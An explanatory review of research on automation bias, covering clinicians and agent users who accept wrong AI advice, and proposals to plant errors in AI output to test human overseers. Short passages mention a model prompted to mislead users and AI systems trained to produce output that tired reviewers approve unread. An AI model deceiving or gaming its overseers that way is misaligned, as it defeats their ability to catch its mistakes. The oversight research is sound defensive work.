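When an AI system advises a doctor on a scan or asks a programmer to approve a command, often only one person can catch a mistake, whereas many employees can report the same phishing email. To measure how well people catch these mistakes, researchers need to know how accurate they are with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. Without the no-advice figure, researchers can't tell how much wrong advice lowers accuracy and how much correct advice raises it.

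In a 1992 aviation experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, which served as the baseline, 25% made the same mistake, so about a third of the errors made with the automated checklist would probably have happened anyway.

### Reading mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on AI advice in medical imaging, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

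| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly after a correct suggestion | Graded correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. But it warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The gap also overstates the harm, because it includes the benefit of correct suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded half of the mammograms correctly on their own, that benefit would account for half of their 60-point gap.

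A University of Nottingham study published in July 2026 provides the missing baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, missing 14 cancers and marking 14 normal mammograms as suspicious.

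For cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is a clear omission error, because the same readers had found many of these cancers without the AI.

Eye-tracking showed only small changes in how readers looked at these cases. They made 6% fewer fixations per second, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. That seems too little to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they would otherwise have found, although an average can hide a failure to look at the one spot that matters. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

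The readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they deferred blindly to the AI. The AI's low scores may have reassured them. In one published example, six of the ten readers marked a normal mammogram on their own, but only two did so after the AI had marked it with scores of 10% and 35%. The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone without strong support from the AI. In signal detection terms, this would be a stricter criterion, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

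The tool can still improve screening overall. If an AI misses 10% of cancers and lowers readers' sensitivity to those by 32 points, a gain of 4 points on the other 90% more than makes up for it. Gains of that size are realistic for less experienced readers. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of senior residents from 55% to 64%. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

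### Checking an AI's reading or a colleague's

Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI does the first reading. Four radiologists were the second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the first reader's marks, which came from the AI in about half of the cases and from a radiologist in the rest. Independently of who had made the marks, the researchers told the second readers in half of the cases whether the first reader was a human or an AI.

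When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI. Most of the difference came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms. Part of the reason may be that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms over large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses.

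The effect of naming the first reader is easier to interpret, because the researchers decided at random whether to do so. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the first reading, and in 13.6% when they did not. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (81%) than when a person did (85%), because the AI's first readings contained more false alarms.

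Second readers found it harder to catch a missed cancer than to dismiss a false alarm. Across all first readings, both human and AI, they dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found a cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings that had missed one. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

Explanations may help when the AI's mistake is visible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately altered AI advice in 36% of cases, but in only 18% when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation. Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%, a much smaller gap than in Dratsch's experiment.

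Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by all cases instead of by the AI's errors. In a lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists did worse by adopting wrong AI advice in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate was 10% when measured against its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The rate must be higher among the assessments in which the advice was wrong. Correct advice led the experts to fix a mistake only 29 times, so changing their minds introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

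### Physicians who knew that AI can be wrong

Training in AI did not prevent automation bias in a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

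Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. As in Dratsch's experiment, some of this loss occurred because physicians lost the benefit of good advice, since everyone in the comparison group had access to correct recommendations.

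*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment, published in November 2026, that tested whether physicians notice when an AI gets worse. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers cut in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly.

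The 58% can be read more favourably, because all the advice in the last block was wrong and physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting it. They therefore overruled the AI more often than they followed it, even though most of them didn't report a decline. Without a figure for unaided accuracy on the same sounds, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 42% was caused by the AI's advice. More than a third of the participants were also still in training.

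A common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence for it is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. In the heart-sound experiment, however, deciding first did not improve performance, and the group that decided first did worse than the other group in the last block (52% against 65%). Pesapane's radiologists followed altered advice about equally often whether they saw the AI's advice before deciding (36%) or after (34%). Deciding first at least gives the researcher or employer a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

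### Correct advice that people reject

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used such a record to count errors in both directions. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw an AI system's response and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the response, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

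The physicians lost more right answers by rejecting correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. Of the 215 questions they first answered wrongly, the AI was right on 171, and they accepted its answer on 110 of these and rejected it on 61. Of the 521 they first answered correctly, the AI was wrong on 48, and they kept their own answer on 31 of these and changed it on 17.

By the same counts, the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting everything it suggested. Accepting its advice only when it was right would have raised their score to 94%. If a hospital worried only about automation bias and taught its doctors to be more suspicious of an AI this good, it could easily lower their accuracy.

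These physicians erred mainly because the sources they checked misled them, not because they failed to check. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they found no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been more confusing to begin with. Even so, encouraging people to check more often would not solve this problem, because these physicians were already checking.

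Trials suggest that physicians with access to a chatbot leave much of its ability unused. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnosis and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which physicians did better. They scored higher with the AI than without it, but still did not clearly beat the AI alone. Part of the gap may come from physicians asking the wrong questions rather than rejecting good answers.

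Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when the machine outperforms people. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. This is consistent with the evidence on automation bias, since one group of doctors can make both errors on different cases, as Chanda's physicians did. Fear of lawsuits may also push doctors to defer to an AI, because those who disagree with it could be more likely to lose a malpractice case (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

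Disagreeing with an AI is often the right decision. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection* (2025), a study of children with brittle bones, the majority of radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and was right 76 times. Whether people reject too much advice depends on how good the advice is, so counting rejections is not enough to tell.

### Do warnings help?

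The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants classified images of made-up tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

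The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two descriptions of the AI's reliability against no description. The second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that never received advice. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
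|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The task was easy without AI, as the unassisted group made mistakes on only 4% of these samples. The group that received wrong recommendations from an AI made mistakes on about a third, although the sample was on the screen in front of them. Vicente and Matute assigned people to the groups at random, so this is strong evidence that the advice caused the errors.

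The evidence that warnings help is weaker. The warning reduced errors by about 12 points in the second experiment and by 3 in the third, where the difference was not statistically significant. The combined reduction was roughly 9 points, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved. In the first experiment, students told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong did not differ significantly from those told that 80% were correct, so the case for stressing errors over accuracy rests on a pattern in the averages.

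Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was off. They base this on the finding that the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without advice, whereas the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so these comparisons do not establish that the warning protected people. It may have, since the second experiment's results also suggest that it did.

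Not knowing how often the AI failed can't explain why people followed it. In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who received advice said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. A warning mostly gave them information they would soon have found out themselves. It might help more with an AI that fails too rarely for people to notice. The participants were laypeople with no real patients, so results could differ for professionals who answer for their decisions.

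### Losing the skill to check

In the third experiment, people who had not been warned adopted the AI's mistake during a task that took only about 13 minutes, and they kept making it after the AI was off.

That is a learned bias, whereas Bainbridge worried that skills fade without practice. Medical Economics cites endoscopists as a documented case of such fading, pointing to a 2025 study of how well they detected growths without AI after working with AI-assisted colonoscopy. This matters for oversight because a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also worse at noticing the ones an AI misses.

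However, a lower detection rate among AI users may have causes other than lost skill. Patients may differ from one period to another, doctors may be busier, and a department may send its difficult cases to the rooms that have the AI. Doctors used to a prompt may also search less carefully on days without one, but could recover quickly once they adjust. To separate these explanations, a hospital could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then test both groups unaided on the same recordings. A second test some weeks later would show whether any loss lasted.

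### Cars, missiles and accounts

Experiments rarely cover the organisations in which people use automated advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), partly fills this gap with case studies of users, design and organisational policy.

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In its first fatal American crash, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. American regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million cars to add more prominent alerts and suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed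 to pay attention. Drivers needed no training for the update, and four months later the regulator began investigating whether it was adequate.

Kahn and colleagues compare the designs of Airbus and Boeing and conclude that each company's approach to cockpit automation carries its own risks, even with highly trained pilots. They also compare two organisations, the US Army with its Patriot missile system and the Navy with AEGIS. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Kahn and colleagues use AEGIS as an example of the opposite error, in which people caused harm because they were biased against the automation.

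Their clearest example of institutional deference is the British Post Office, which prosecuted 736 of its branch managers on the evidence of a faulty accounting system that did not use AI. It did so because its management found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves than that the software was wrong. Closer attention by individual operators would not have helped, because the branch managers had no power to overrule the computer.

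Like the railway accidents, these cases show ways oversight fails, but not how often it does. They suggest that training the person at the screen is only part of the remedy.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

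A 97% approval rate does not by itself show how well users catch dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9%. Users who reject 3% could be rejecting every dangerous command along with many harmless ones, or they could be rejecting only harmless commands they dislike and approving all the dangerous ones. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything, but a plan involves more choices and gives people more to disagree about.

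Many people also choose not to be asked for permission. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some time turned the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. That may be a sensible way to save effort on routine commands in a test folder, but it is complacent if the commands could destroy something valuable.

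Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out how often people catch them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although people who get through many requests may simply be quicker to approve.

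This is a large sample for a first failure, and the true catch rate for such testers is probably within about two points of 13.6%. Programmers at work may catch more, because the testers used an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. However, the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low catch rate, but with a miss rate of 86%, the true catch rate could be much higher and manual review would still look unreliable.

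Anthropic's test worked like the experiments with physicians. Dratsch, Pesapane, and Vicente and Matute also planted wrong advice, so they knew exactly which recommendations people should have rejected. Researchers can therefore use planted errors to measure reliance on AI, if the errors resemble real ones. The measured rate may change when errors are rarer, since most of these experimenters made the AI wrong in a sixth to a half of cases, far more often than the lung pathology system was.

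None of these researchers tested whether planted errors make people better at catching real ones. That would take a randomised trial, which airport screening also lacks. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt that planted errors would help, because most of the physicians did not report that the AI had become worse even as it gave them more and more wrong answers.

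## Should wrong advice be injected to test the people who supervise AI?

An employer that plants errors in AI output during ordinary work can count how many its staff catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest proposal for doing this. In its main example, doctors use an AI system to draft replies to patients' emails. The system adds a small but medically important mistake to about one draft in a thousand, and the email software prevents that draft from going out. A doctor who tries to send it is told of the mistake immediately, and one who keeps failing might have to take a course. Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to simulated phishing, which is discouraging because phishing training has had little effect on how many employees fall for an attack.

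The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has suggested something similar. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) presents the fake weapons used in airport screening as a way to keep people alert when they supervise automated decisions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regular injected anomalies, if an institution can use them "without adversely affecting operator performance or impacting individuals".

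*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls planted errors canaries and suggests that someone who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks inject errors periodically. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to report what share of planted flaws get past both their automatic monitors and their human reviewers. They would also use deliberately flawed proposals to test the people who approve major decisions, such as releasing a model.

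Apart from airports and medical laboratories, few organisations seem to run tests like this regularly. American laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples, and only the organisers know the test samples' results beforehand. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a coding study, but the people it tested were hired for the purpose. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies.

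### The case for planting errors

Suppose a hospital's doctors review 20,000 AI recommendations a year, 100 of which are wrong, and catch 50 of the errors. The hospital learns about those 50, but it can't tell whether there were 55 errors in total or 500. If it plants 200 errors and the doctors catch 100, it can estimate that they catch about half of all errors and therefore missed about 50 real ones.

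Planted errors also help reveal when a reviewer has stopped reading. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations may find it harder to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable. A doctor who approves 500 recommendations unread will pass two or three errors on average, and perhaps nobody will trace them back to the doctor. If the hospital plants one error per 100 recommendations, the same doctor has a 99% chance of approving at least one and will hear about it at once.

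In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters and concluded that people and AI together may get the best results with a worse AI, because people leave too much to a good one. Injection would give reviewers some of the experience of working with a worse AI without letting the extra mistakes take effect. Because reviewers would soon learn which mistakes were planted, injection partly answers Bainbridge's objection to making the computer fail more often.

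Nobody knows whether planted errors make people better at catching real ones. Hunter and colleagues proposed a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, but apparently nobody has run it. One group would work unaided, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors with feedback. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the planted errors and feedback reduce over-reliance, and whether they lower the overall score by making students reject good advice. An hour-long test couldn't show whether any benefit lasts for months at work.

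### How far the railway comparison holds

Railways have long tested drivers with unannounced red signals, which are safe even if the driver misses them. A planted recommendation for the wrong dose could harm a patient if the doctor doesn't catch the error, so it is more like a false green signal, which no railway could safely stage.

Some planted advice errs on the safe side. If the AI marks a healthy area on a scan as suspicious, the usual result is an unnecessary second look. But a hospital that planted only such errors would not learn how often doctors miss cancers because the AI left them unmarked. Many decisions also have no safe side. A train can nearly always stop safely, but wrongly refusing someone a benefit may do as much harm as wrongly paying it.

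Another difference is that a driver passes the test by obeying the equipment, while a reviewer passes by disbelieving it. A railway can therefore test its drivers without giving them a reason to doubt its signals, but doctors who keep finding planted errors might well start to doubt the AI. Such doubt can lead people to disregard a system, as when the Union Pacific engineer stopped obeying restrictive cab signals after many false ones, although nobody had marked those false signals as tests.

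The railway example therefore supports unannounced testing in general, but it does little to show that planting wrong advice is safe. Airport screening and laboratory testing are better precedents, because a fake gun can't hurt anyone and no patient is waiting for the result of a planted sample.

### Intercepting the error before it takes effect

The hospital could get the same protection if its software can hold a recommendation back. A test would then work as follows:

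1. A small team outside the department picks cases at random, leaving out emergencies and anything that cannot safely wait.
2. A specialist writes the error, preferably copying one that the AI has really made, and confirms that a careful doctor could find it from the information on the screen. The software stores the original recommendation.
3. The software blocks every route by which the altered recommendation could take effect, such as the order to the pharmacy, the message to the patient and the entry in the medical record. Only then does it show the altered version to the doctor.
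4. The doctor accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, as in any other case.
5. The screen immediately reveals the test, restores the original recommendation and asks for a fresh decision. It does this even when the doctor caught the error, because rejecting a planted error doesn't settle how to treat the patient.
6. A second person confirms each day that every test case has a real decision and that no altered text remains in the records.

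The hospital should also keep the doctors' responses to tests out of the AI's training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that developers who treat approval as a sign of success may train AI systems to produce output that tired people approve without thinking. A planted mistake that a doctor approved would be an especially bad example for the AI to learn from.

The block has to be reliable, but it need not be perfect for the programme to prevent more errors than it causes. If the doctors miss 60 of the 200 planted errors each year and the block fails once in 1,000 times, a planted error will reach a patient about every 17 years. If it fails once in ten times, six will reach patients every year. Even if the programme prevented more than six real errors a year, the hospital would have planted the six that reached patients, and few patients would accept that.

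For some work, no block makes live drills safe enough. Hunter and colleagues rule them out in nuclear command and control, where they consider it too dangerous for an AI ever to mislead its user, and would run drills only in a separate training environment. They also suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when work becomes urgent. That is sensible, but if doctors did so whenever they were busy, there would be no tests during the hours when attention is probably worst.

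### Good advice that people reject

Intercepting planted errors protects patients from the tests, but patients can still be harmed if the tests make doctors too suspicious of the AI's advice. A file from the research lab of CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, notes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some people accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

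In the hospital example, suppose the 200 planted errors raise the doctors' detection rate from 50% to 70%, so that they catch 20 more of the 100 real errors. Suppose also that wrongful overrides, in which a doctor rejects correct advice, rise by one percentage point. With 19,900 correct recommendations, that means 199 more wrongful overrides, or about ten for each extra error caught. The programme then does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about ten times as bad as a wrongful override.

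One percentage point may be optimistic. If the doctors initially reject 2% of correct recommendations and catch half of the wrong ones, their sensitivity (*d′*) is about 2.05. If the tests make them more willing to object without improving their sensitivity, they will have to reject about 6.3% of correct recommendations to reach 70% detection. The table compares the two cases and adds a third, in which the AI is much more reliable.

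| Assumption | Extra real errors caught | Extra correct recommendations rejected | Rejections per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful overrides rise by one point | 20 | 199 | 10 |
| Doctors only become readier to object | 20 | about 860 | 43 |
| Overrides rise by one point, but the AI makes only 2 errors a year | 0.4 | 200 | 500 |

The last row weakens the case for injection. The main reason to plant errors is to counter boredom, which is presumably worst when the AI is almost always right, but that is also when there are the fewest real errors to catch. With a very reliable AI, planting errors is worthwhile only if a single missed error would be disastrous.

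A hospital can reduce the harm from wrongful overrides by having a colleague review every rejected recommendation. If the colleague restores nine in ten of the correct ones, only about 20 of the extra 199 wrongful overrides stand. The doctors' time may be a bigger burden than those remaining overrides. If doctors catch more errors by spending an extra 30 seconds on each recommendation, that adds 167 hours a year. The 200 tests would take ten hours, at three minutes each.

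*EduPanel* (2026) shows why a test should also count objections to correct advice. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the hospital's doctors would catch 44 real errors and object to 1,990 correct recommendations. But the experts often didn't act on their objections. They revised their own rating 21% of the time when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. The hospital should therefore record its doctors' decisions as well as their objections.

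### How much the results can show

With 200 tests a year, the hospital can measure the detection rate of its doctors as a group fairly well. If they catch 140, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200)).

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. Someone with a miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* tests in a row, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. The true miss rate could still be 1.5% after 200 tests without a miss, and about 15% after 20.

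The results are much less precise for individual doctors. If ten doctors share the 200 tests, each takes 20, and a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points. At one planted error per 1,000 recommendations, the rate in the email example, each doctor would take two tests a year. One test a year is almost useless for judging a doctor, because one who misses half of all errors has an even chance of passing, and one who catches 90% will still fail about one year in ten.

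AI companies would face the same problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that each week, people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work that automatic monitors flag. One planted flaw per 100 reviewed records would give only 26 tests a year. Flaws scattered across all agent activity would hardly ever reach a person, so they would mostly test the monitors.

None of these margins shows whether people also catch more real errors. To have a good chance of confirming a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the hospital would need about 90 real AI errors reviewed by doctors who take the tests and 90 reviewed by doctors who don't. The AI errs about once in 200 recommendations, so the hospital would have to audit about 36,000 recommendations, nearly two years' work. Several hospitals could share the task.

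### Realistic errors and learned cues

A test with errors that are too easy to find overstates how well people catch mistakes, and realistic errors take a lot of work to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark for AI reviewers of psychology papers, with ten planted errors in each of ten papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them quickly. Making them harder meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice that something important was missing.

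Planted errors take less work to produce if an AI writes them. Hunter and colleagues instructed a small language model to mislead its user, and it confidently gave a wrong answer to a medical exam question that it usually answered correctly. But a model that has been told to deceive may write differently from one that is mistaken. Its errors could be more persuasive than natural ones, or reviewers could learn to recognise their style.

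Reusing the AI's own past mistakes avoids this problem, but the hospital knows mainly about the mistakes that somebody caught. Those were probably easier to catch, so testing doctors on them would overstate how well they catch errors. The hospital could correct for this by having specialists search a random sample of approved recommendations for missed errors.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise a test from something other than the error, such as a slight delay while the software sets the block, a familiar patient or a warning from a colleague. Pistillo and colleagues think that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The hospital can check by comparing how often its doctors catch planted and real errors. If they catch 90% of planted errors but audits show that they catch only 50% of real ones, the tests are too easy or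 the doctors have learned to spot them. A programme that runs for years will need new errors regularly, as airports have found with their image libraries.

### Trust, consent and punishment

Planted errors are a mild form of deception, and they can damage trust in the employer as well as in the AI. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff may become anxious because someone could trick them at any moment, or may turn to unmonitored AI tools from the internet. Using those tools would be worse than having no tests, since the hospital could no longer see the advice its doctors were following.

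Announcing the programme removes much of the deception without spoiling the test. The hospital can tell its doctors that it plants errors, how often, what it records and who sees the results, while keeping the individual cases secret. Airport screeners know that fake weapons may appear, and American train crews know that managers stage signals. The hospital should also either tell patients when it uses their cases or use invented ones. Revealing each test immediately afterwards helps doctors judge the AI fairly. In the example, doctors review 300 wrong recommendations a year, but the AI itself produces only a third of them. If doctors didn't know which errors were planted, they could easily conclude that the AI is three times as unreliable as it is.

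*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes canaries and similar monitoring as workplace surveillance, and notes that managers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. If the hospital punishes missed errors but ignores wrongful overrides, doctors protect themselves best by rejecting any advice that seems slightly doubtful.

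Railways can take away an engineer's certificate for passing a staged red signal, but there the rule is clear and the signal unmistakable. A subtle error in a recommendation is easier to miss, and 20 tests a year are too few to rank doctors fairly. In American Banker, Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Hunter and colleagues would start with a simple warning and go further only if the person keeps failing. Both approaches seem better than discipline after a single miss, as long as the hospital also counts wrongful overrides.

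Low scores may also result from how an organisation sets up the work. EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If the employment service had planted errors and blamed the advisers who let them through, it would have punished some of them for following their managers' instructions. Team results could still have been useful to show that the advisers' review gave job seekers little protection.

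### Other ways to check the checkers

Several other methods involve no false advice, such as having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The evidence that this reduces automation bias is mixed, and doing it for every case loses most of the time the AI saves. But the hospital could hide the advice in a random 200 of the 20,000 cases and compare the doctors' decisions with the AI's. This would show how well the doctors do unaided and whether their skills are fading. It wouldn't show how they respond to wrong advice, so it complements planted errors but doesn't replace them.

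Second readers can catch more errors directly. If each of two doctors independently catches half of the AI's errors, together they catch 75%, which is better than the 70% assumed for injection. But this requires another 20,000 reviews. The gain also shrinks if the same advice misleads both doctors. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the total is 60%. EDPS says that having reviewers work in parallel rather than in sequence, without seeing each other's decisions, encourages independent thinking. Second readers make most sense for the minority of decisions with serious consequences.

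Audits of past cases use real errors, so their realism is not in doubt, but they come too late for the people affected and need a large sample. The EDPS's checklist gives a 10% sampling rate as an example. At the hospital, that would be 2,000 recommendations, about ten of them wrong. If the doctors had caught five of the ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The hospital needs audits anyway, to find out how often the AI is wrong and which errors are worth planting.

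An organisation can also test people and an AI together before deploying it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately well and badly. Nobody outside the test can come to harm, so the designers can include dangerous mistakes. But people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and a short test will not reproduce the boredom of a long job.

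If people catch very few errors, it may be better to remove the human check. At the start of the example, the doctors catch 50 errors and wrongly reject 398 correct recommendations (2% of 19,900). Leaving aside the doctors' time, the check is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about eight times as bad as a wrongful override. Otherwise, the hospital might do better to spend the money on a more accurate AI or on automatic checks.

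A human check that has no real influence on decisions offers an organisation little legal protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on people. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes official guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape these restrictions by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as fully automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. Removing that person therefore doesn't change the decision's legal status, and the organisation has to meet the conditions for automated decisions either way.

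### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Being aware of this bias is easier than resisting it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling this awareness, although they often do not employ the people who oversee the system.

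Article 14 does not require anyone to test overseers with planted errors, and neither does Article 26, which covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Employers must also tell workers before introducing high-risk AI at the workplace. A deployer could use results from planted-error tests as evidence that its overseers are competent, but it is free to use other evidence.

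Knowing how often an AI is wrong may do little to stop people from following its mistakes. Vicente and Matute's participants had a fairly accurate idea of the AI's error rate and still followed many of its errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is effective and developing ways to test it remain challenges.

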